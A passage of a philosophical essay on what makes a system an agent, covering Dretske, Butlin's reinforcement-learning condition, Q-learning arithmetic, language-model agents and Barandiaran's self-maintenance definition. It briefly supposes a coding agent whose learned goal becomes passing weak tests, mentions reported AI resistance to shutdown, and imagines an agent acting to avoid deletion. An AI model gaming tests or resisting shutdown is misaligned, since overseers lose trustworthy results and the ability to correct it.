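Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have reliably got the bird a red pellet, and the bird would not have formed the habit. The connection between the state and red pellets therefore helps explain why the bird now pecks.

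Dretske was willing to call this state a belief that red pellets are present, but his three conditions do not mention belief, and we can check them without deciding whether the bird has a mind. They exclude the thermostat because it did not learn the connection between its internal state and the heating; an engineer made that connection.

### Why learning?

Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning should matter so much. Evolution or a designer can also connect a state to a movement *because* the state indicates something useful. As Butlin notes, Dretske could answer that if learning were not required, plants and thermostats would be agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside the plant must track the season. But this answer only repeats the verdict that Dennett wanted Dretske to justify.

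A better answer is that learning makes a system less dependent on what its designer knew. Räz (2016) develops this idea in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that agents need control over what they do, which means owning the mechanism behind their behaviour, and that they come to own it by learning. In his example, a program must block an attacker who shows an arrow pointing left or right before each move. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program, but rewards for successful blocks gradually make the correct responses more likely. The designers did not tell the program what the arrows mean, and it contains no representation of reasons or intentions.

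Räz accepts that a newborn baby is not yet an agent, and some readers will agree. But the learning requirement also rules out unlearned animal behaviour, which is harder to accept. A spider can spin a web without practice, and ants may build nests largely by inherited routines. Activities like these made acting look different from burning in the first place. The bacterium is ruled out too, because natural selection, not learning, explains why it swims towards food. Dretske could consistently say that such behaviour has a function but is not action, though agency would then be much rarer than most biologists would expect.

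Dretske also thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence must result from learning and nothing artificial can result from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks. If learning is what matters, some machines should qualify, and Butlin worries that too many of them meet Dretske's conditions.

### AlexNet meets the conditions

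AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives a picture and gives each category a probability. The training program then uses the correct label to change the network's numbers slightly, so that the correct category would have received a higher probability. The program repeats this with many pictures. Computer scientists call this supervised learning because the feedback includes the correct answer.

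After enough training, some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and leads the network to answer "panda". Training preserved this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore satisfies all three of Dretske's conditions, just as the bird does. But it does not seem to pursue anything. Its function is to classify pictures, much as the heart's function is to pump blood.

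Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, outputs joystick moves, and gets the game's score as its reward. Nobody tells it which move would have been best. Its moves also affect what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture it receives next.

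Unlike AlexNet, DQN can therefore produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is not rewarding in itself but has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

### How later rewards change earlier choices

To learn the value of grinding beans, a program has to give earlier steps some of the credit for later rewards. DQN does this by comparing successive predictions. Haas explains the idea with a weather forecast. If on Monday I think there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday I think the chance is 60%, I can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

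The program stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is its estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action there with the highest estimated value. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The program multiplies the error by a step size and adds the result to Q(s, a).

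In a simple game, a player can pick up a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the round, or take a key, which scores nothing. With the key, the player can open a chest, which scores 10 points and ends the round. The step size is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0.

In the first round with the key, taking it produces no error, because it brings no reward and the value of opening the chest is still 0. Opening the chest produces an error of 10, so the value of opening it rises to 5. In the second round, taking the key still brings no reward, but it leads to a situation now valued at 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of taking the key rises to 2.25.

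| Rounds with the key | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

The coin's value can never rise above 1, so after two rounds the program prefers the key. The program must sometimes try actions that look worse, because if it had taken the coin first and then always chosen the action with the highest value, it would never have found the chest. It takes the key because doing so led to the chest in the past, and we can see this in the arithmetic without supposing that the program wants anything.

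If γ were 0, the value of the key would stay at 0, and the program would learn only which action brings the largest immediate reward. Since γ determines whether later rewards can influence earlier choices, it is reasonable for Butlin to find a difference here, though it is odd that changing one number could turn an agent into something else.

### Butlin's condition

Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs in response to inputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

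This is also Butlin's account of what it is to have a goal. In our game, the numbers that make the program take the key have a function, since they persist because of their effects. We can also explain the program's whole sequence of moves by the reward that such sequences brought. For Butlin, to explain the moves this way is to attribute a goal to the program as a whole, and the program does badly by that goal's standard when it takes the coin.

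Engineers often stop training a game-playing program once it plays well enough. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the trained program usually counts as an agent only when considered together with its training. Butlin counts it as an agent by itself, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He adds that such programs become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

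Butlin's condition excludes some systems that look like agents. A chess program that searches through possible moves may play very well, but if its programmer supplied both the rules and the method of scoring positions, it has learned nothing, so Butlin would deny that it is an agent. The chess computer Dennett used to introduce the intentional stance may well have been of this kind.

Butlin also generally excludes programs for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The player's choice does not affect which machines are available next, so the player cannot reach a better situation. The condition seems too strict here. A gambler who tries an unfamiliar machine to find out how well it pays may lose money now to make better choices later, and this looks like using a means to an end. Butlin would still count the gambler as an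 agent because of everything else she has learned, but would not count a program that did only this.

### The mimic

We can use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves as DQN. We show it a screen and correct it when its move differs from the one DQN would make. Eventually the two networks may play identically. Butlin claims that DQN is an agent and its mimic is not. The consequences of moves shaped DQN's learning directly, but they affected the mimic only through the examples it learned from.

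The hardest case for Butlin's condition is a copy of a trained system. Suppose that instead of training a mimic, an engineer copies DQN's learned weights onto another computer. The copying is no more sensitive to consequences than the mimic's training was. If the copy is an agent, a system can owe its agency to learning that took place elsewhere, and we need to know why the mimic cannot do the same. If the copy is not an agent, moving a program from one machine to another can destroy its agency, which is hard to believe.

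Butlin could reply that the copy is the same learned system in a new place, but that the mimic is a new system with a different history of learning. This may be right, though it depends heavily on what counts as the same system. It also means that we cannot tell whether a program is an agent by examining its present structure and behaviour, however thoroughly.

### Acting for reasons

DQN stores the values of actions but not what the actions lead to. Other programs also learn a model of their environment, which records what is likely to happen after each action, and use it to compare sequences of actions before choosing. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of expected results and another of expected rewards, and searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the sequence with the highest total expected reward.

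The difference becomes clear when circumstances change. Suppose the program from our game has learned to value the key at 9, the chest at 10 and the coin at 1, and someone then empties the chest. If the program starts one round in front of the chest with the key in hand and gets nothing, the value of opening the chest falls to 5, but the value of taking the key is still 9. The program will take the key for five more rounds before that value drops below the coin's. A program that searched ahead could record that the chest is now worth nothing, work out that the key no longer leads to any reward, and take the coin in the next round.

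Butlin (2023) claims in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that programs which search ahead in this way can act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such a program represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts. For example, the fact that the key opens a full chest is a reason to take the key, and the program stops taking it once that is no longer true.

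Dung objects that this is only a more flexible form of control. When I reach for a glass, my brain compares possible movements of my arm, but I am not aware of the comparison and cannot reflect on it, so its results are not *my* reasons for moving one way rather than another. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can examine its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether everything that acts for reasons needs this ability. Requiring it would set a high standard, since a cat that waits for a dog to leave probably does not examine its reasons.

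The example of the glass shows that searching ahead is not sufficient for acting for reasons in the full human sense. The program could still be acting, because Butlin treats acting for reasons as an addition to minimal agency, the least that a system needs to count as an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher minimum, requiring an agent to be able to model the results of its possible actions. By that standard, a program that only stores values would not be an agent even if it learned to take the key.

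### Do people work this way too?

In the 1990s, researchers found that the activity of dopamine neurons in mammals closely matches the error term in this kind of learning. The neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. Haas says researchers have since used the same framework to study attention, memory, economic choice and addiction, but adds that it would be useful even if brains did not literally carry out these calculations.

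Evidence also suggests that people search ahead. In some experiments, a choice affects which options a person will probably have next, and only the later choice brings a reward. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) points out that people's earlier choices often depend on both these probabilities and the value of the later options, as we would expect if they were simulating the outcomes. The paper concludes that planning just is simulation of this kind, and uses this to criticise Bratman's view that forming an intention ends deliberation about goals and begins deliberation about means. If planning compares whole routes together with their results, people choose ends and means at the same time.

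The experiments support the claim that people simulate outcomes, but they are a weaker argument against Bratman. Someone deciding to spend Saturday at the beach may simulate the alternatives to compare them, then stop comparing once the decision is made. The decision would still settle the matter in the way Bratman describes.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, considers it plausible that human beings have the same basic architecture as programs that learn from reward, with deliberation and self-control built on top, but calls this an open empirical question. If he is right, learning from reward does not separate people from machines, though the source of the reward still differs. A researcher decides what earns DQN points, whereas nobody awards people points for eating an apple, so their brains must somehow turn the taste into a reward. This difference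 leaves open whether a designer's choice of reward prevents a goal from being the machine's own.

### Language models before and after training by reward

When a language model learns to predict existing text, the text supplies the right answer each time, and the model's guess has no effect on which words come next. Butlin therefore groups this training with AlexNet's and concludes that models with no other training are not agents.

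The way people use these models can hide this. When a model writes a paragraph, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so planning ahead would be useful. But according to Butlin, the model cannot produce one word for the sake of later ones unless its training included the effects of its words on its later input and it has some way of evaluating whole sequences. Some translation programs compare several possible sentences before choosing one, but he does not count this as agency either, because they do not choose a sentence for its effect on what they will receive next.

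Training by reward can supply what is missing. Rewarding a complete answer also credits its early words for what they led to. Sripada illustrates learning from reward in machines with a model that solves a puzzle: Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, so how many sisters does Martin have? Before it answers, the model writes that there are three girls. If training rewards only the correct final answer, that line plays the same role as the key in our game.

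It is harder to object that a model only responds to its own words, and changes nothing outside itself, when developers train a language-model agent on tasks such as repairing software and reward it when the tests pass. The agent's request to open a file changes what it reads next, and opening the right file helps earn the reward only by making a successful repair possible. An agent trained this way seems to satisfy Butlin's condition. Its goal, in his sense, would be whatever the training rewarded. If the tests are poor enough that bad software can pass them, that goal could be passing the tests rather than writing good software.

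Developers also train models to imitate the successful work of other models. Suppose two language-model agents repair the same program in the same way, but one learned from rewards while the other learned only to predict what the first would write. The second is a mimic, so on Butlin's account only the first acts, even if both would respond identically when a test failed or a tool stopped working. A user could discover this difference only by asking how the developers trained the agents.

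A model could also become part of an agent without such training. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a person would respond to each of several remarks. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its remark accordingly, it would be selecting outputs for their consequences. So a developer who adds this kind of search to an ordinary language model may be making it part of an agent.

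### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house. He behaves exactly as Davidson would have, but he has never learned anything, and natural selection did not produce him.

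If proper functions depend on history, Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood. If content depends on functions too, his thoughts are not about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to express the contrary intuition, asking whether Swampman does not laugh if you tickle him. It counts Dretske's theory of content among the targets, along with those of Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander.

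Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. This is less absurd than it sounds, because some facts depend on history. A burn from a lamp can look exactly like sunburn without being sunburn. Swampman would also soon start to learn. If he burned his hand on Davidson's stove and afterwards used a cloth, learning would explain why he used it, and he would have begun to act as an agent.

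However, this implies that Swampman is not acting when he first drives home, even though he steers around a fallen branch, brakes for a child and takes another road when the bridge is closed. We would explain each of these movements by what he was trying to avoid or reach, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that explanation. He would also pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test at once, since he would behave differently if his movements had different effects. A system's history seems to matter more to what it is *supposed* to do than to whether it is acting.

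Butlin considers the alternative of defining agents by their present capacity to learn which outputs are useful for later reward. This could include Swampman, who has the capacity as soon as he exists. But the game-playing program DQN lost this capacity when its engineers stopped training it, so we would have to say that it then stopped being an agent. We could instead require only that a system reason about consequences when it chooses. This would also include Swampman, but according to Butlin it would not separate DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

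### A line between kinds of training

We can state Butlin's condition entirely in terms of inputs, outputs, feedback and the changes that feedback causes. "Reward" here means a number and need not involve pleasure, and "learning" means changing in ways that improve the system's results. So the condition meets the strong requirement, as long as we do not follow Dretske in calling a learned internal state a belief.

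On Butlin's account, some machines and some living things are genuine agents, and others are not. DQN qualifies, as do language-model agents that learned from the results of their actions and the many animals that learn in a similar way. AlexNet, the thermostat, a chess program with built-in rules and a language model that has only learned to predict text do not qualify, and neither does the bacterium or, probably, the scarlet gilia. Even if two networks have the same design and make the same moves, one can be a genuine agent and the other not, because their developers trained them differently. If Butlin is right, the artificial agents that fail to qualify do so because of how they came to produce their outputs, not because people made them.

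## Must an agent build and maintain itself?

A bacterium that keeps failing to find food eventually falls apart, but a computer is unharmed if the game-playing program it runs loses every game. Some philosophers and biologists think agency depends on this difference. A bacterium has to keep doing things to go on existing, so there is something for it to succeed or fail at, even though it has never learned anything. On this account, the bacterium is an agent and the program is not, which is the reverse of what Butlin's learning condition implied.

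Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave the account its best-known form in *Defining Agency* (2009). They reviewed definitions from AI and robotics, including Russell and Norvig's, and objected that most of them rely on words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", which are no clearer than "agent". They thought these definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They drew three conditions from this idea and called them individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

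### Being one thing

The individuality condition says that an agent must make itself distinct from its surroundings. We can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one system, a workplace, but only our interest in them unites them. Physical forces hold the parts of a clock together, but Barandiaran and colleagues thought that someone still has to decide what belongs to it *as a clock*. Similarly, they thought that people usually call a robot one agent only because its frame holds its parts together and its designer has a use for the whole. A living cell, by contrast, produces its own components and the membrane that encloses them.

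They supported this condition with a regress argument. Suppose a thing is an individual only because an observer picks it out. The observer must also be an individual, so a second observer must pick out the first, and so on without end. They quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from the living beings who recognise it.

The argument shows that some individuals must exist without anyone picking them out, but not that every agent must be one of them. Robots might be agents even if they count as individuals only because people, who are individuals in their own right, pick them out. The case for requiring self-production therefore depends mostly on the normativity condition, where self-production is supposed to explain how a system can have goals.

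### The gliding bird and the diver

Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. On one precise definition, a system acts when it supplies the energy. A cell then acts when it pumps ions through its membrane, but not when it swells because water seeps in. This definition fits gliding birds poorly, because a gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind but still steers by slight movements of its wings and arrives where it was heading. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called a soaring bird's behaviour passive because the wind supplies the energy.

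Another approach is to look for a statistical pattern in which changes in the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues apply this idea to a person who dives off a cliff into the sea and another who falls off. During nearly all of the descent, gravity and air resistance determine how both bodies move. The difference lies in a split second at the top, and we would be unlikely to detect it statistically without records of a great many almost identical descents.

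Their own proposal is that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the environment, which means that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They expressed this in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment, so dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which they change. F and G are the rules for these changes, and each depends on both states. Q is the set of conditions under which the rules operate, such as whether there is rock under the diver's feet. The part of Q that changes is p, and Δp is the change in p. H gives the change in p that results from the system's state, and T is the interval during which this happens.

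Before the diver jumps, she and the rock press against each other, and the first two equations describe both sides in the same way. Then her leg muscles contract and push her off the edge. This change in S changes p, and she is then in free fall. The asymmetry lies in the third equation, which does not include the environment. If the edge had crumbled under her, p would also have changed, but because of E. In the bird's case, the angle of the wings is part of p.

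This handles both examples, but Barandiaran and colleagues conceded that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a changed condition or as one more variable. If we treat the diver's contact with the rock as an ordinary variable, her jump may look like any other interaction. This is a form of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues find throughout agency.

The equations are also easy for a machine to satisfy. A thermostat does so whenever it switches on the heating, and some machines have much more influence than that. According to Facal, Bergerot discussed empowerment, a measure of how much control a system can have over its environment, and pointed out that it shifts attention from goals to control. A system could have a great deal of control without having any use for it.

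### Norms that come from the system

The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, which is an individual, but they are not actions she performs. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that an agent's behaviour must also be subject to a norm, a standard that the system can fail to meet. For example, a cell can fail to restore its balance after a disturbance. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to obey it.

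They also required the norm to come from the system itself, so a designer's judgment that a machine has done well is not enough. A cell would decay if its activity stopped, a condition they call precariousness, so certain things are good or bad for its continued existence whatever an observer wants.

They applied the conditions to the first five cases in the table. The last two rows apply the same reasoning to a thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger.

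| System | Does it make itself an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in a substance by passive osmosis | Yes | No, the flow needs no control by the cell | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
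| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, the kitten needs warmth | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No, a factory made it | Yes, it switches the heating | No, a person chose the setting | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, people build and repair it | Yes | No, designers chose its tasks | No |

The robot vacuum cleaner is the most difficult case among the machines, because recharging keeps it running much as eating keeps an animal alive. But a bacterium's activity builds and replaces its own parts, including those of its spores, whereas cleaning and recharging don't build any part of the robot. This matters more than the robot's ability to sit for months with a flat battery, without much harm, and then start again. That ability can't be the whole difference, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant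 spores.

### The definition

The conditions tell us what to look for, but Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three. In their definition, a system S is an agent in a particular interaction with an environment E if and only if the following statements are true:

1. S is a network of processes. Each one depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible, and it would tend to run down in isolation.
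2. E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
3. S needs certain conditions to continue. The organisation of S determines what these conditions are, and they depend in turn on E.
4. S alters the constraints on how S and E interact.
5. This alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a simplified protocell, or precursor of a living cell, that we can use to see how the clauses work. It contains three reactions:

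A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane around the mixture. If one molecule of A goes through all the steps, the overall result is

A + F → 2A + W + M

So each molecule of food yields one extra A, one molecule of waste and one piece of membrane.

The reactions form a network of the required kind. The first needs the A that the third produces, and it supplies the B that the second needs. Without food, all the A eventually turns into C and the reactions stop. The food supply affects the network but is not part of it, because it does not depend on the reactions in the way they depend on one another. The system itself determines the conditions it needs in the sense that a protocell with different chemistry would need a different food.

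Norms also arise from what the protocell needs to survive. Membrane molecules decay, so B has to react fast enough to replace them or the protocell will disintegrate. The membrane must let food in slowly enough to prevent bursting and quickly enough to keep the reactions going. If the protocell adjusts its membrane to achieve this, it satisfies the last two clauses. Barandiaran considers this adjustment a minimal candidate for agency, and swimming towards food a more recognisable one.

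None of the five clauses mentions goals or actions, so the definition isn't circular. It also applies to one interaction at a time, so the same cell can be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane.

### Self-maintenance without life

Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly denied that only living things are agents, although summaries often present their account that way. They thought that an organism which has to regulate its interactions is an agent, but that other things could be too. The processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise concludes that an autonomous system need not be alive in the biological sense. If chemists built a protocell that fed and repaired itself, it would be a genuine agent even though people had made it.

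In 2009 nobody had a complete example. Barandiaran and colleagues observed that existing models usually dealt with half the problem. Some models simulated chemical networks that produce themselves but do very little to their surroundings. Robots moved and responded to their surroundings, but their movements did nothing to maintain their own organisation. Work between these two kinds included simulated cells and oil droplets that propel themselves by a chemical reaction.

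It is unclear whether a simulated cell could ever meet this requirement. Its membrane is a set of stored numbers that decay only if the program reduces them. A simulated metabolism may build nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But the objection is weaker when the self-maintaining thing is a pattern of behaviour, because a program can produce a real pattern of behaviour in a robot.

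Researchers have explored this possibility with a simulated robot that forms habits. Each time the robot responds to its sensors with a movement, its controller becomes more likely to produce that movement in similar circumstances. Tendencies it does not repeat fade. Some habits last because the movements they produce return the robot to the circumstances that trigger them. When the environment changes, a habit sometimes changes in a way that helps it persist. If anything here is an agent, it is the habit rather than the robot's body, which the habit does not help build.

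The example shows that self-maintenance need not involve chemistry, but also that it can be fairly easy to achieve. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition in the text makes another more likely. The repetition sustains itself, but nobody would call the repetition an agent. A plausible candidate for agency would have to consist of several habits that depend on one another and respond when something threatened them.

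### Flames and storms

A candle flame maintains itself too. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and becomes vapour, and the burning vapour produces more heat. The rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, and the flame alters its surroundings in ways that keep it burning. It therefore seems to satisfy all five clauses, but, as Tomczyk says, we would definitely not consider a candle flame or a hurricane an agent.

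Barandiaran gives two reasons for excluding storms and similar phenomena. The first is that their parts don't have different jobs, as the parts of a cell do. For example, heating a thin layer of liquid from below can produce a regular pattern of circulating currents, which carry heat upwards faster than the still liquid did. The pattern helps to keep itself going, but every molecule contributes in much the same way. This reason is weaker for the candle, where melting, evaporation and burning make different contributions. Barandiaran also accepts that there are intermediate cases, such as the largest thunderstorms, which have distinct parts and individual histories but adapt very little.

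His second reason is better. A tornado lasts while the weather supports it, but it can do nothing to survive when the temperature or pressure changes. Similarly, a flame that is running out of oxygen shrinks and goes out. A bacterium, however, can respond when conditions get worse. It swims in a fairly straight line while the concentration of food is rising and changes direction more often when the concentration is falling.

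The definition should therefore require both that the system's effects on its surroundings help to maintain it and that, when its existence is under threat, it changes what it does in a way that tends to reduce the threat. Tomczyk explains that Di Paolo separated self-production from adaptivity on similar grounds, since a system might produce itself without having any means of compensating for trouble. Requiring a response to threats excludes the flame, but a thermostat has that sort of feedback, so the account still needs self-production to exclude the thermostat.

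### Actions that harm the actor

People do many things that are bad for their survival. A smoker who lights a cigarette is acting, even though smoking damages the body that makes her an individual. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) can explain this because it holds that a person is also a network of habits, which has its own norms and which she maintains by exercising those habits. Each cigarette helps to preserve the habit of smoking. Similarly, a philosopher struggles to write a good paper because she identifies herself as a philosopher, whatever this does for her health.

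This makes the account more realistic about people, but also much easier to satisfy. Almost anything we do repeatedly strengthens our tendency to do it again. A nervous tic that became stronger with repetition would also maintain itself, yet the account was supposed to separate actions from tics and tremors. Defenders could require a habit to support the person's other habits, though smoking may not do that either.

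A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is a more serious problem, because he destroys his habits along with his body. His leap doesn't help to maintain any process that constitutes him, yet it is a clear example of an action. We could say that he acts on values that made him who he was, but then an action can express the agent's organisation without maintaining it, which contradicts the definition. We could also require only that an agent's behaviour *usually* helps to maintain it. Then the soldier is an agent, but we still need a way to tell his leap from a tremor, since both belong to someone who usually maintains himself.

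When a honeybee dies after stinging an intruder, the sting may still help to maintain the colony, so another possible reply is that the colony is the agent. Tomczyk reports a similar point about the kitten from the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, who said that if we treat the whole cat family as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside it. The definition limits what we can treat as one system, because it requires the processes in the network to depend on one another. The mother could live without the kitten, but her milk dries up if no kitten feeds, so there is some dependence in both directions. The definition allows for agents at several scales, but it is still odd to say that the colony stings the intruder and the bee does not.

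Adler's bacteria, which swim towards chemicals they can hardly use, raise a related difficulty. Their sensors respond to the chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole is like a constraint from outside. By that standard, a bacterium with such sensors resembles a thermostat inside a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the problem in their table by listing only a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism. They leave open what to say about reflexes and other mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism.

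### Burge on primitive agency

Also in 2009, in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", the philosopher Tyler Burge defended the agency of simple organisms on different grounds. He argued that agency is older than perception and representation. A paramecium is a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. It does not represent where it is going, but Burge thought that its swimming is still action. He thought so because the behaviour belongs to the whole organism, which coordinates it, and has a function in the organism's life, such as feeding or escape. Natural norms are standards for performing these functions well. They apply to the paramecium even though neither it nor anyone else set them.

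Burge's account deals more easily with harmful actions. The bee as a whole coordinates its sting, so it acts, whether or not it survives. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical is still swimming. A tremor is not an action, because the person does not coordinate it. Burge can say all this without asking whether each piece of behaviour helps the organism survive.

However, it is harder to tell when a whole organism coordinates something than to check whether two chemical reactions depend on each other. It is also unclear what follows for machines. A robot that coordinates its wheels and brushes to cross a room looks rather like the paramecium, and its movements have a function. To deny that the robot acts, we have to explain why a function that comes from a designer is not enough, and Burge's idea of coordination does not provide that explanation.

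### Intelligence without agency?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models, including those connected to tools and memory. They grant that if having a mind were a matter of drawing inferences from representations, it would be hard to deny that these systems are agents. But they think the systems fail the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly satisfy the asymmetry condition.

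On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain a language model, and that the system could equally be the text it is processing, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware. The second point is good, but dependence on others does not by itself disqualify a system, since human infants cannot survive alone either. The infant differs from a language model because its own activity continually builds and repairs its body, while answering questions does not build any part of the model.

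They say that a language model's standards come from the error measure its developers used in training, and that the model detects its mistakes only when someone prompts it. The claim about mistakes is out of date. Models trained to reason at length often correct themselves mid-answer, and a language-model agent that reads the result of a failed test can try another repair. Their more basic point, about where the standards come from, still stands, because the agent doesn't begin to fall apart if the second repair fails too.

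Tools and memory help with the asymmetry condition because they give a model more influence over its own later input. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the basic model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison suggests that memory is not the main issue, since Leonard would be an agent even without his notes. On this account, he is an agent because he has a body and habits that he maintains.

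They conclude that a language model is an automaton that can take part in conversation, or a "library-that-talks". It carries out operations, which other people define, whereas an agent performs actions, which it defines itself. They suggest "task" as a neutral word for something a machine can do as an operation and a person as an action, such as summarising a report. The model's output can look purposeful without being so, because its structure reflects the purposes of the people who wrote the training text.

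In Facal's report, Barandiaran suggests that contemporary AI may be intelligence without agency, whereas Floridi considers it agency without intelligence. They disagree less than it seems, because Floridi's concept of intelligence is more demanding than Barandiaran's and his concept of agency is less so. Both could accept that these systems solve difficult problems but neither understand what they are doing nor maintain themselves.

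In Barandiaran's view, a machine can show flexible, goal-directed behaviour and still not be an agent. To explain goal-directedness, Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who says that if we keep a system's goal fixed and vary the circumstances, its means should change systematically. A good chess program does this in every game, so on this view it fails to be an agent only because it does not produce and sustain itself.

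Suppose that a language-model agent sells software repairs and uses the income to rent the computer it runs on. If it earns too little, the computer's owner deletes it, so it lowers its prices when business is bad and moves to a cheaper computer when rents go up. The repairs and the computing depend on each other, and the agent changes its behaviour in response to threats, which the flame could not do. It therefore seems to satisfy the definition. Other people make its chips and electricity, but a bacterium doesn't make its own sugar either. Someone who still refuses to call this system an agent probably thinks that an agent must be alive.

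Participants in the IVADO symposium disagreed about whether apparent resistance to shutdown in advanced AI systems is a sign of emerging agency. On the 2009 definition, such resistance would not be enough to establish agency, because it could show at most that a system acts to preserve some of its processes. We would also have to know whether those processes sustain one another or whether people keep them running for their own purposes.

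A language-model agent might also be part of a genuine agent without being one itself. Tomczyk argues that when a person and a device continually influence each other during a task, they can form a single extended agent, although only the person is alive. The person supplies the self-maintenance and the values. A programmer and a language-model agent that repair software together might form such an agent.

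### Does "sense-making" bring the mind back in?

Barandiaran and colleagues say that when a system regulates itself in the way they describe, its interactions become meaningful *for the agent*. They call this sense-making. Critics may suspect that sense-making is another name for having a mind, since things usually make sense only to someone who can think.

"Sense-making" is a technical term here. Something in the environment makes sense to a system if it plays a part in how the system corrects a departure from its own norms. Sugar is meaningful to a bacterium because the bacterium needs sugar and changes course to get it. Tomczyk therefore holds that a system can meet the three conditions without intentions, concepts or self-awareness. Deleting the word "sense-making" would leave the five clauses unchanged, so the definition meets the strong requirement.

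The mental element is harder to remove from the idea of a norm. If B reacts too slowly, the protocell will disintegrate, but it does not obviously follow that B *ought* to react faster. A candle will go out if its wax stops melting, but few people think that the wax ought to melt. Defenders can say that "ought" only states what the system needs in order to continue. That involves no mind, but it is less clear why this norm gives a system a goal of its own when a thermostat's setting does not. Or they can say that continuing to exist matters to the organism, but then they have to explain how anything can matter to a creature that feels and wants nothing.

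Barandiaran and Almendros sometimes seem to prefer the second answer. They write that ChatGPT lacks the "concern or awareness for goal achievement" that turns an operation into a purposeful act, and they appeal to the experience of intentionally reaching for something. But a bacterium, their main example of an agent, is presumably not aware of its goals either. If lacking awareness were enough to disqualify ChatGPT as an agent, it would disqualify the bacterium too.

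The 2009 definition is more consistent, but it also has a strange consequence. If a woman needed no food and her body, memories and habits could not decay, nothing she did would help keep her in existence. By this definition, she would not be acting even if she painted the sea, disliked the sky and painted it again.

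## Are goals set by a designer the machine's own?

Somebody chose the thermostat's setting, whereas the bacterium's goal of reaching sugar did not come from a designer. Some philosophers think this difference in where goals come from shows that machines do not act, whether or not an agent has to maintain itself. Aristotle drew a similar distinction between natural things and things people make.

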